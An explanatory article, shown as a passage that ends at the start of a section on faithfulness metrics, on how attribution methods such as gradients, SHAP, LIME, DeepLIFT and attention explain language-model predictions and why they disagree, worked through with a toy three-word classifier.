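# How explanation method, model architecture and task affect the reliability of post-hoc explanations of language models

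## What is a post-hoc explanation, and what does it mean for one to be reliable?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model made a particular prediction. It is constructed after training and doesn't change the model. For models that process text, the account is usually a list of scores, one per word. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, give the example of a content moderator handling an appeal, who needs to find which part of a post led a model to remove it as misinformation. Word scores could save the moderator a lot of reading if they are right. But the many methods for computing them often give different scores for the same prediction. Researchers have been trying to work out which scores to trust, and how much that depends on the explanation method, the model and the task.

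### One review, two explanations

Take the one-line review "Great movie for a great nap!". Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022), in *ferret*, a paper about a software library for comparing explanation methods, ran it through a model that labels short texts as negative, neutral or positive. The model gave "positive" a probability of 0.92. They then applied several explanation methods to that output. Two of the methods, SHAP and Gradient, produced these scores:

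| Word | SHAP | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| movie | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| for | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| a | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| great | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| nap | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| ! | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Going by SHAP, the two occurrences of "great" account for most of the prediction and "nap" for none of it. Going by Gradient, "nap" matters more than any other word. Same model, same sentence, same output. (The review is of course a joke at the film's expense, so "positive" is the wrong label. That doesn't disqualify the example, since wrong predictions are often the ones that people most want to understand.)

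A model that assigns texts to a fixed set of labels is a *classifier*. The most familiar classification task is sentiment. Another is natural language inference, in which the classifier decides whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The classifier outputs a *predicted probability* for each label, and the label with the highest one is the prediction. The text enters the model as *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each number in the table is an *attribution score*, an estimate of how much a token contributed to the prediction. A procedure that produces such scores is an *attribution method*. Many papers call the scores "saliency scores" instead.

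*When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) distinguishes post-hoc explanations from models that are interpretable by design. A simple model that counts words and multiplies each count by a weight is interpretable by design, because anyone can look up the weight for "great". A network with a hundred million parameters can't be read this way, so a separate procedure has to produce the explanation, which is then called post hoc. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) warns that the claim that a model is interpretable by design needs checking like any other.

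### The models

Four types of neural network recur in this research.

A *convolutional network* (CNN) slides small pattern detectors along the text, each covering a few neighbouring words at a time. It suits tasks where a short phrase determines the label wherever it appears in the text. Minaee, Kalchbrenner and colleagues (2020) give "I like" and "endangered species" as examples in *Deep Learning Based Text Classification*.

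A *recurrent network* processes text one token at a time and updates a running summary at each step. The usual kind is the *LSTM* (long short-term memory), which adds a memory cell and gates that control what enters the cell, what stays and what leaves. This helps an early word affect the outcome many words later. Studies often use a bidirectional LSTM, which consists of two LSTMs that process the text from opposite ends.

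Transformers process tokens together rather than one at a time. In every layer, a transformer recomputes each token's representation (the list of numbers that represents it in the model) as a weighted mixture of the representations of other tokens. These weights are called attention. In a *transformer encoder* such as BERT, the mixture can include words to the token's left and right. Training consists largely of hiding some tokens and having the model predict them from the rest.

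In a *transformer decoder* such as GPT or Llama, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, and the model is trained to predict the next token. This makes decoders suitable for writing text. According to *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), the smaller version of BERT and OpenAI's original GPT had nearly identical architectures apart from the restriction to earlier tokens. In the nap review, a decoder's representation of the opening "Great" therefore contains no information about "nap", whereas an encoder's can.

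Both kinds of transformer begin with pre-training on large amounts of unlabelled text. One way to turn the pre-trained model into a review classifier is *fine-tuning*, which adds a small output layer and trains the model further on labelled reviews, adjusting its parameters. The other is *prompting*, which changes no parameters. The user writes the task into the input, perhaps with a few solved examples, and reads the label from the text the model generates. OpenAI used GPT-3 this way for every task in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020).

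Fine-tuned encoders are still widely used for classification because they are cheap and fast, although large prompted decoders get most of the public attention. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) reports 90 million downloads of the base version of BERT in March 2025 alone. Fine-tuned encoders are also easier to explain in practice. Attribution methods generally need the predicted probability, and some also need the model's internals. A fine-tuned encoder supplies both, but *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) notes that a large model behind a commercial interface often returns only the label or a provider-specific substitute for a probability.

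Finally, training involves chance. A *random seed* is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. In fine-tuning, it controls the order of the training examples, the starting values of the new output layer, and which units are randomly disabled at each step by dropout, a training technique (Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert, 2026, *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*). Two runs with different seeds therefore produce models with the same architecture and training data but different parameters.

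### What "reliable" can mean

Which of the two columns of scores is reliable depends on what "reliable" means, and the literature doesn't use the word consistently. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only for stability under small, harmless changes. In a broader sense, reliability covers faithfulness, agreement, input stability and retraining stability, and an explanation can have some of these properties but lack others.

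**Faithfulness** is how well an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its prediction. Deleting words is a rough way to check it. If the SHAP scores are faithful, removing both occurrences of "great" should lower the positive probability a lot, and removing "nap" should barely change it. (Gradient instead measures how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each word's numerical form, which is one reason the columns needn't match.) Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies the model, so it is bound to be wrong somewhere, and users need to know whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task or group of inputs.

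**Plausibility** is how closely an explanation matches the words that people mark as reasons, which researchers call a human rationale. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) gives "great movie" as a typical rationale for a positive review. Plausibility is easy to measure once people have marked the words, but it doesn't test whether an explanation is right, because the words people would have used themselves tell them nothing about the model. In the nap review, for example, a reader who gets the joke may well prefer the Gradient scores, because "nap" is the word that gives the joke away. But the model's output was "positive", so "nap" cannot have affected the model the way it affects the reader.

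Jacovi and Goldberg describe a more extreme hypothetical system, which highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to rely on the classifier when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights are unrelated to the words behind the prediction. Conversely, a faithful explanation can look absurd to a reader. If a classifier has learned from its training data that exclamation marks go with praise, a faithful explanation would rank "!" highest, which is what the developer needs to know.

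**Agreement** is how similar the explanations of different methods are for the same model and input. Neely and colleagues say two methods agree when their rankings of the words correlate strongly, and by that standard SHAP and Gradient agree poorly on the nap review. When two rankings disagree, they can't both be the right answer to the same question. Agreement is harder to interpret, because two methods that take the same shortcut may well make the same mistakes.

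**Input stability** is how little an explanation changes when the text changes slightly. If replacing "movie" with "film" barely changes the model's output, the explanation's scores should barely change either. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) counts sensitivity as a fault of the explanation only where the model itself is robust to the change. If replacing "great" with "awful" changes the output, an explanation that stayed the same would be suspicious. A slight change is also hard to define for text, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe. A pixel can be brightened by one per cent, but a word can't be changed by such a small amount.

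**Retraining stability** is how little an explanation changes when the same model is retrained with a different seed. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2024) holds that a fair test requires retrained models that do not differ significantly in accuracy, compared only on texts to which they all give the same label. The predictions then give no reason to prefer one model over another, so if the explanations still differ, an explanation from just one of the models depends partly on the seed. The attribution method may not be at fault, because two models can predict "positive" for different reasons. If one relies on "great" alone and the other on "great" together with "movie", a faithful method has to return different scores for them, which lowers its retraining stability.

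The terms for these last two vary. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), for example, uses "stability" only for changes to the input, and "robustness" for changes to the model, the data or the explanation method's settings.

Neither kind of stability means much on its own. A method that gives the first word of every text a score of 1 and every other word a score of 0 would be perfectly stable on both counts, because its scores would not change when the review was reworded or the model retrained. A second method built on the same rule would agree with it perfectly, yet the scores would carry no information about any model. They would even look plausible on the nap review, where the first word is "Great", which SHAP also ranks joint top, but on "The plot is wonderful" the method would pick "The". Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity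 of Explanations* that the explanation least sensitive to the input is a constant, which is uninformative. Real attribution methods can also favour certain positions in the text, though more mildly. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) call this systematic preference a position bias and argue that it can arise from the method, the type of model and the seed.

### Changing one thing at a time

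Suppose one team reports that SHAP gives faithful explanations of an LSTM on film reviews, and another reports that Gradient gives unfaithful explanations of BERT on sentence pairs. The two reports differ in attribution method, architecture and task, so nobody can tell which factor made the difference. A *controlled comparison* changes one factor and holds the others fixed.

The explanation method is the easiest factor to isolate. One can run both methods on the same trained model and the same texts, as in the nap example. Any difference between their explanations must then come from the methods, or from chance if a method involves random sampling.

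The effect of architecture is much harder to isolate. Replacing BERT with Llama changes the attention pattern, but it also changes the number of parameters, the pre-training data and the training recipe. To avoid this problem, Weller and colleagues built Ettin, a set of paired encoders and decoders ranging from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The models in each pair have the same data and layer sizes, and differ only in attention pattern and training objective. Those two are hard to vary separately, because predicting the next token is trivial for a model that can already see it.

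Task is probably the hardest of the three factors to isolate, because changing it can change several things at once. Moving from film reviews to another task can change the length of the texts, the vocabulary, the number of labels and the difficulty of the problem. The classifier also needs new fine-tuning, so strictly speaking it is no longer the same model. Loncour and colleagues compare a task on French press articles with one on scientific abstracts, and name the length and language of the texts as possible contributors to any difference between the two.

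A gap between two architectures might be no bigger than the gap between two training runs of either one, so a careful study trains several models per architecture, each with a different random seed. A comparison that changes one factor also strictly holds only for the settings that stayed fixed. For example, a method could do best on an LSTM and worst on a transformer, and a study confined to LSTMs would miss this. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) concluded that a thorough evaluation has to include different groups of methods, different tasks and different architectures, and noted that existing studies usually covered at most two of these.

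## How do the main explanation methods work, and why can they differ on the same model?

Explanation methods can disagree about the same model even when each works as designed. A toy classifier with three words shows why and is small enough to work through by hand.

Suppose a sentiment classifier reacts only to "superb", "brilliant" and "funny". Write a, b and c for these words, each 1 if the word is in the review and 0 if it is absent. The classifier's output is

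$$f = 0.7\,(a \text{ OR } b) + 0.3\,c$$

A review scores 0.7 if it contains "superb", "brilliant" or both, plus 0.3 if it contains "funny". For the review "Superb, brilliant, funny", f = 1. Some methods also need an output for inputs between 0 and 1, so we write OR as a + b − ab, which equals OR whenever a and b are 0 or 1.

Which word matters most? Some of the methods below put "funny" first, and others put it last.

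### Gradients

*Gradient saliency* scores each input by how fast the output changes when that input changes slightly:

$$s_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The computer runs the model forwards to get the output (a forward pass), then works back from the output to the inputs (a backward pass) to get all the derivatives at once. This takes little compute but requires the model's parameters. In the toy classifier, ∂f/∂a = 0.7(1 − b). Because "brilliant" is present, b = 1 and the derivative for "superb" is 0. The derivative for "brilliant" is also 0, because "superb" is present. The scores for "superb", "brilliant" and "funny" are therefore (0, 0, 0.3).

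*Input×Gradient* multiplies each derivative by its input, $s_i = x_i \, \partial f/\partial x_i$. The product estimates how much the output would fall if the input were reduced to zero and the output changed linearly. It needs the same model access and computation as the gradient alone. Every input here is 1, so the scores are again (0, 0, 0.3).

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use almost the same example to criticise gradients. Their network has two inputs, either of which is enough to produce the full output. When both are on, a small change to either one doesn't affect the output, so both gradients are zero. They call this saturation. A method that looks only at small changes would therefore assign no importance to either input.

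*Integrated Gradients* looks further away. The user picks a baseline x′, an input that stands for "no information", and the method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

$$s_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

In practice the integral is a sum over steps, often between 20 and a few hundred, and each step requires one forward and one backward pass. For text, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, suggests a baseline in which every word's numerical representation (its *embedding*) is all zeros.

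With the toy classifier's baseline at (0, 0, 0), the derivative for "superb" is 0.7(1 − α) at a fraction α of the way along the line from the baseline to the input. It falls steadily from 0.7 to 0, so its average is 0.35. The scores are (0.35, 0.35, 0.3), and "funny" now ranks last. They add up to 1, the difference between the classifier's outputs at the input and at the baseline. This property is called *completeness*.

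### Passing scores back through the layers

*DeepLIFT*, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues proposed, replaces derivatives with differences. It runs the model on the real input and on a reference input, and records how much each unit in the network changed between the two. Going back through the network, it then gives each unit a multiplier. For a unit with one input x and one output y, the commonest rule (the Rescale rule) sets

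$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}$$

where Δ is the difference from the reference. Multipliers combine from layer to layer as derivatives do, and a word's score is its own difference from the reference times its combined multiplier.

Applying this to the toy classifier requires knowing how the network computes OR. One way is 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), where ReLU is a standard unit that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves others unchanged. At the reference (0, 0, 0), the unit receives 1 and outputs 1. With both words present, it receives −1 and outputs 0. The multiplier is (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = 0.5, although the gradient at that point is 0. "Superb" and "brilliant" each get half of the 0.7, so the scores are (0.35, 0.35, 0.3). The method needs access to every layer, two forward passes and one backward pass.

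*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts with the output value, calls it relevance, and divides it among the units of the layer below according to what each contributed. If unit i has value $x_i$ and connects to unit j with weight $w_{ij}$, and $b_j$ is unit j's constant term, the basic rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{b_j + \sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

This repeats down to the input. LRP also needs access to every layer, and takes one forward pass and one backward pass. On the same network, the ReLU unit outputs 0 and so receives no relevance to pass down. The 0.7 goes to the constant term, and the words get (0, 0, 0.3). These scores match Input×Gradient because, as Shrikumar and colleagues note, the original LRP rules, without later changes for numerical stability, equal Input×Gradient up to a scaling factor.

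DeepLIFT and LRP scores depend on how a network is implemented as well as on what it computes. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists *implementation invariance* among the common requirements for an attribution method, which means that two networks that compute the same function should get the same scores. SHAP meets this requirement, but DeepLIFT and LRP don't. This complicates comparisons between architectures, because these two methods could give different explanations for networks that behave identically.

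### Removing words

*Occlusion*, or leave-one-out, removes one word at a time and records the drop in output:

$$s_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } i)$$

Removing each token in turn takes n + 1 model calls for a text of n tokens and requires access only to the model's output. Removing "superb" doesn't change the output, because "brilliant" still adds 0.7. The scores are (0, 0, 0.3).

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Start from an empty text and add the words one at a time in some order, crediting each word with the change in output when it arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Equivalently,

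$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

where S runs over every set of the other words. In the toy classifier, "superb" earns 0.7 if it arrives before "brilliant" and nothing if it arrives after, so its average is 0.35. The values are (0.35, 0.35, 0.3).

Computing Shapley values exactly requires running the model on all 2ⁿ subsets of a text's n tokens, which takes over a million calls for 20 tokens. *Shapley value sampling* therefore draws a limited number of random token orders, with roughly n calls per order.

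*KernelSHAP* gets at the same values by regression. It switches random subsets of words off, records the outputs, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present. The fitted coefficients are the scores. What makes them Shapley values is the weight on a subset that keeps k of the n words, a formula that Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, set out:

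$$\pi(k) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

KernelSHAP gives infinite weight to the empty text and the full text, so the linear model must match the model's output on both exactly. With three words, the other six subsets each have weight 1/3, and the best fit is again (0.35, 0.35, 0.3). *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the original SHAP paper, found that KernelSHAP needs fewer model calls than Shapley sampling to reach similar accuracy.

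*LIME* also fits a linear model g to randomly thinned-out copies of the text, but gives more weight to copies that are close to the original:

$$\min_g \sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(z)/\sigma^2\big)$$

Here z is a copy, D is its distance from the full text, and σ is the width, which the user sets. The method calls the model once per copy.

LIME can rank "superb" above or below "funny" in the toy review, depending on the width σ. If D is the number of missing words, each missing word multiplies a copy's weight by λ = exp(−1/σ²), which is between 0 and 1. When the linear model has a constant term and is fitted to all eight copies, the score for "superb" is the weighted average output with the word minus the weighted average output without it. This equals 0.7λ/(1 + λ), while the score for "funny" is always 0.3.

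With λ = 1, all copies count equally and LIME gives the Shapley values, (0.35, 0.35, 0.3). At λ = 0.75, all three words score 0.3. The scores for "superb" and "brilliant" fall to 0.23 each at λ = 0.5 and to 0.06 each at λ = 0.1. As λ approaches 0, only the full text and copies missing one word still affect the scores, which approach occlusion's (0, 0, 0.3).

### Attention

Attention weights need no extra computation, because a transformer produces them while making the prediction. Each token has a query vector and a key vector. In each layer the model compares every query with every key and turns the results into weights:

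$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Q and K hold the queries and keys, $d_k$ is the length of each query and key vector, and softmax makes each row of weights positive and sum to 1. Every layer of a transformer has several "heads" that do this calculation in parallel. The base version of BERT therefore produces 144 tables of weights for one text, which the user has to combine into one score per token.

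*Attention rollout* does so by following the mixing from layer to layer. It averages the heads in each layer, averages the result with the identity matrix I (because each token also carries its own representation forward), and multiplies the layers together:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_L + I)\cdots\tfrac{1}{2}(A_1 + I)$$

Neely and colleagues take the row for the classification token, a special token whose final representation BERT-style models use for the prediction. They note that rollout assumes token identities combine linearly and only through attention. Both versions require one forward pass and access to the model's attention weights.

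The toy formula doesn't determine any attention weights, because transformers with quite different attention patterns could compute it. Attention weights are also the same whichever label is being explained, so they can't separate evidence for "positive" from evidence for "negative". Eggen and colleagues try to address this by multiplying the weights by the positive part of their gradients for the chosen label, then using Shapley's formula to divide the result among the tokens. They use this product in place of the model's output, so they don't need to run the model again for each subset of tokens, but the resulting scores are faithful only to the extent that the product reflects the model's actual output.

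### Different questions, different answers

| Method | Access needed | Cost for n tokens | Scores for "superb", "brilliant", "funny" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | Gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward pass | 0, 0, 0.3 |
| Input×Gradient | Gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward pass | 0, 0, 0.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward pass per step | 0.35, 0.35, 0.3 |
| DeepLIFT | Every layer | 2 forward, 1 backward pass | 0.35, 0.35, 0.3 |
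| LRP | Every layer | 1 forward, 1 backward pass | 0, 0, 0.3 |
| Occlusion | Output only | n + 1 calls | 0, 0, 0.3 |
| Shapley sampling | Output only | About n calls per order | 0.35, 0.35, 0.3 on average |
| KernelSHAP | Output only | 1 call per subset | 0.35, 0.35, 0.3 |
| LIME | Output only | 1 call per copy | From 0.35, 0.35, 0.3 to 0, 0, 0.3 |
| Attention, rollout | Attention weights | 1 forward pass | Not determined |

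All of these scores are correct, but they answer different questions. Occlusion is the right method for finding out what happens if the reviewer deletes one word, and it shows that only "funny" makes a difference. Shapley values are better for dividing the credit for the whole output among the words, and they split the 0.7 equally because the two words are interchangeable. Readers go wrong when they take the answer to one of these questions as the answer to the other. For example, "superb" has a Shapley value of 0.35 but an occlusion score of 0, because the classifier uses the word but deleting it alone doesn't change the output.

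The methods disagree only because of the OR. "Funny" acts independently of the other words, and every method that produces a definite score assigns it 0.3. The more words interact in a model, the more the methods can differ.

The gradient-based scores also depend on the model's behavior at inputs between 0 and 1, which correspond to no real text. A network could instead compute OR as b + ReLU(a − 2b), which gives the same output as a + b − ab for all eight combinations of present and absent words, so occlusion and Shapley values don't change. But gradient saliency and Integrated Gradients now both give (0, 0.7, 0.3), assigning all the credit for the OR to "brilliant". In a real language model, the in-between points are embeddings that correspond to no word.

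### Redundant text in a real model

Language models often read overlapping text. Many systems search a document collection and paste several passages into the prompt, and two of those passages may well contain the same fact. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, using GPT-2, an early OpenAI decoder, and the question-answering dataset SQuAD. They split each prompt into units (instructions, passages and the question), added duplicated or overlapping units, and kept only cases in which the model's output stayed the same.

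The paper's own method, RISE, scores each unit by how much information it adds about the output beyond what the rest of the prompt provides (conditional mutual information), then rescales the scores to sum to 1. It resembles occlusion and treats duplicates the same way. The paper proves that two units that are exact copies both score zero, just as "superb" and "brilliant" do. In the paper's illustration, two people tell a traveller to turn left, and the explanation is supposed to credit the first and ignore the second, but the formula gives neither any credit.

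In one of the paper's prompts, removing units one at a time gave the question 92 per cent of the importance, the second passage 8 per cent, and the instructions and the other two passages nothing. RISE-Lite, a version of RISE that needs less computation, gave the question almost nothing and divided the importance among the instructions (27 per cent) and the three passages (21, 39 and 12 per cent). According to the paper, the results differ because GPT-2 can't produce the answer without the question, so removing the question always ruins the answer, however much the passages matter. But RISE also measures the information that would be lost without a unit, so its near-zero score for the question is surprising. The score may come from how RISE-Lite estimates that information rather than from how RISE defines importance.

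The wider results don't clearly favour RISE. On 30 prompts with overlapping passages, RISE and leave-one-out removal had identical averages on both of the paper's measures. A separate test on 20 SQuAD examples measured how much duplication fragments a unit's importance, where lower is better. RISE scored 0.50, better than removal at 0.73 but worse than plain attention at 0.29. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that redundancy makes methods diverge in a real model than that RISE solves the problem.

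### Settings inside a method

Two people can use the same method on the same model and still get different rankings, because most methods leave some choices to the user.

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT score inputs relative to a baseline, also called a reference. In the toy example, moving the baseline from (0, 0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) changes the Integrated Gradients scores to (0.0875, 0.0875, 0.15), so "funny" moves from last to first. This happens once the baseline is more than a seventh of the way to the input, because the two overlapping words receive most of their attribution early on the path. For text, users choose among zero embeddings, padding tokens (the filler that brings texts to equal length) and mask tokens. Neely and colleagues used the padding token. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) calls the reference the only crucial setting of DeepLIFT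 apart from the choice of rule. Averaging over many baselines reduces the dependence on any single one. DeepSHAP does this with DeepLIFT scores, which yields approximate Shapley values.

Occlusion, LIME and the Shapley methods all need the model's output for a text with words removed, and there are several ways to remove a word. Deleting "nap" from the joke review "Great movie for a great nap!" leaves "Great movie for a great!", which is shorter and ungrammatical. Replacing "nap" with a mask token keeps the length, but the reviews used to fine-tune a classifier may not have contained mask tokens, and many decoders have no such token. Averaging the model's output over words that would fit, such as "time" or "evening", turns the joke into sincere praise. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes between replacing a missing feature with a fixed value, drawing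 it from a reference distribution regardless of the rest of the input, and drawing it from values that fit the rest. The last two are equivalent only if the features are independent, and words in a sentence are not.

**The number of samples** can change how a method ranks words. A single random order gives "superb" either 0.7 or 0, never 0.35. With ten random orders, there is a 75 per cent chance that one of the two equally important words ranks below "funny", because only a five–five split keeps both above it. With 100 orders, the chance is about 13 per cent. KernelSHAP and LIME have the same problem when they use only some of the possible subsets. Neely and colleagues drew 1,000 samples per text for LIME.

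**One score per token.** A transformer represents each token as a vector of hundreds of numbers, so a gradient method produces hundreds of derivatives per token, which the user has to combine into one score. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, with derivatives (0.6, −0.6) for "nap" and (0.1, 0.1) for "movie". The mean ranks "movie" higher, at 0.1 to 0. The L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) ranks "nap" higher, at 0.85 to 0.14. Averaging lets positive and negative derivatives cancel, while the norm discards the sign and so doesn't show whether a word supports the label or counts against it. Atanasova and colleagues tested both and found that the choice mattered a great deal. With Integrated Gradients, adding up the values for each token preserves completeness, but taking the norm does not.

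**Which output to explain.** Classifiers compute a raw score for each label, called a *logit*, and then convert it to a probability. The conversion can itself create overlap. Suppose a logit starts at −3 and each of two words adds 6. With both words, the logit is 9 and the probability is almost 1. Removing one word lowers the logit by 6 but the probability by only about 0.05, because the other word is enough to keep the model confident. Both words therefore look nearly irrelevant when occlusion is applied to the probability, but very important when it is applied to the logit.

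### One framework for eight methods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that most of these methods do the same thing in different places. Each approximates the complicated model f with a simple model g, usually linear, over some neighbourhood of the input:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)\big]$$

Here x₀ is the input, ξ is a random change to it, and the loss ℓ measures how badly g matches f after the change. Choosing the distribution of ξ and the loss gives a method:

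| Method | Changes to the input | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | Tiny random nudges | Slope |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | Larger random nudges | Slope |
| Integrated Gradients | Whole input scaled by a random factor from 0 to 1 | Slope |
| Input×Gradient | Whole input scaled by a factor close to 1 | Slope |
| Occlusion | One feature removed | Drop in output |
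| LIME | Random subsets removed, with closeness weights | Output |
| KernelSHAP | Random subsets removed, with Shapley weights | Output |

The eighth method is C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous inputs. To derive Integrated Gradients, we scale the input x₀ by a random factor ξ between 0 and 1. By the chain rule, the slope of f with respect to that scaling is, for each feature, the feature's value in x₀ times its gradient at the scaled input. The linear model's weights w should minimize the average squared distance to these slopes, and the mean of the slopes does this. So w is x₀ times the average gradient along the line from zero to the input, which is the Integrated Gradients formula with a zero baseline.

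Han and colleagues' framework treats an explanation as an approximation of the model's function. DeepLIFT and LRP don't fit this framework because their explanations can depend on how the network implements that function. Han and colleagues don't analyse attention.

The paper also proves a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its error is at least d in some other neighbourhood. The theorem assumes very little about the model being explained, but it guarantees nothing when d = 0, which is the case if that model is simple enough for a simple model to copy it.

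For the toy classifier, the best linear model has a worst-case absolute error of 0.175 across the eight combinations, so d = 0.175. The explanations above have larger errors outside their own neighbourhoods. Occlusion's scores exactly predict the effect of deleting any one word, but they imply that deleting both "superb" and "brilliant" would leave the output unchanged, when it actually lowers the output by 0.7. The Shapley values get that double deletion right but are off by 0.35 for deleting "superb" alone.

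Han and colleagues tested the theory on two tables of numerical data, one on life expectancy and one on credit applications. When they perturbed features by setting them to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient did best at identifying unimportant features. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best. So the choice of test can determine which method does best. The experiments included no text. Han and colleagues recommend gradient methods for continuous inputs and removal methods for binary inputs, but text doesn't fit either category neatly because a word can be replaced by thousands of other words as well as removed. None of the eight methods covers such replacements in general.

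### What complete and linear methods can't tell a user

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that completeness, the requirement that scores account for the model's whole output, can be a disadvantage to users. Their theorems cover methods that are both complete and *linear*, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

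In a model with one feature, completeness forces the feature's score to equal f(x) − f(x′), the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Two such models can both output 0 at the baseline x′ = 0 and 0.5 at the input x = 1. The first model's output rises steadily between these points and is still rising at x = 1. The second's climbs to 0.8 halfway between them and is falling at x = 1. The feature's score is 0.5 in both models, but increasing x slightly from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

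The general theorem concerns a user who wants to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the input, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". Whatever rule the user applies to the score,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true. Each is calculated for the model that makes it lowest. A coin toss already achieves equality. For any local behaviour and any score, the proof constructs a model that has both by adjusting what the model does further away.

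This assumes that the feature is continuous near the input, that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain the constructed counterexamples. ReLU networks easily meet the last condition.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, because training might never produce the awkward models in the proof. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then checked whether the scores could be used to tell in which direction to change a feature, or whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but no method was much better than guessing on images.

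It is less clear how much of this applies to text. The experiments did not include text, and a word that is either present or absent cannot be changed by a small amount. According to the paper, the proof extends to discrete features with more than a few values, which excludes features that are only present or absent. A similar failure still occurs with such features, since "superb" has a Shapley value of 0.35 even though deleting it does not change the model's output.

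The result is also limited to methods that are complete and linear. Sarpong and Commey describe it too broadly, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient always detects whether a model is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in a feature. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* examines how much a user learns about the model as a whole from an explanation, and reaches a less favorable conclusion about gradients. It finds that they are uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, but become informative once the user can assume that the model is simple or robust.

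Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. They calculate that, for ten features, about 20,000 model calls are enough to detect whether a 5 per cent change in the features moves the output by more than 1 per cent, with over 90 per cent sensitivity and no false alarms. This assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change. For the toy classifier, eight calls would be enough to answer every question about removing words.

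## How is reliability measured, and when can two models be compared?

Nobody knows how much each word truly contributes to a trained transformer's output, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly, by changing the text and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Agreement and stability are easier to measure because they only require comparing explanations with one another.

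### Faithfulness scores

DeYoung and colleagues introduced the two most common faithfulness scores for text in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales. Let f be the probability of the label that the model predicts for the full text x, and let T be the words that the explanation ranks highest. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } T)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(T \text{ alone})$$

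If the model used the words in T, deleting them should lower the probability a lot, so high comprehensiveness is good. Keeping only those words should barely lower it, so low sufficiency is good. The name is confusing, since a low "sufficiency" score means the words were sufficient.

Both scores depend on how many words T contains. The *area over the perturbation curve* (AOPC) avoids picking one number by removing the words one after another and averaging the drops:

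$$\text{AOPC}(f, x, r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(x) - f(x \text{ without the first } i \text{ words of } r)\big]$$

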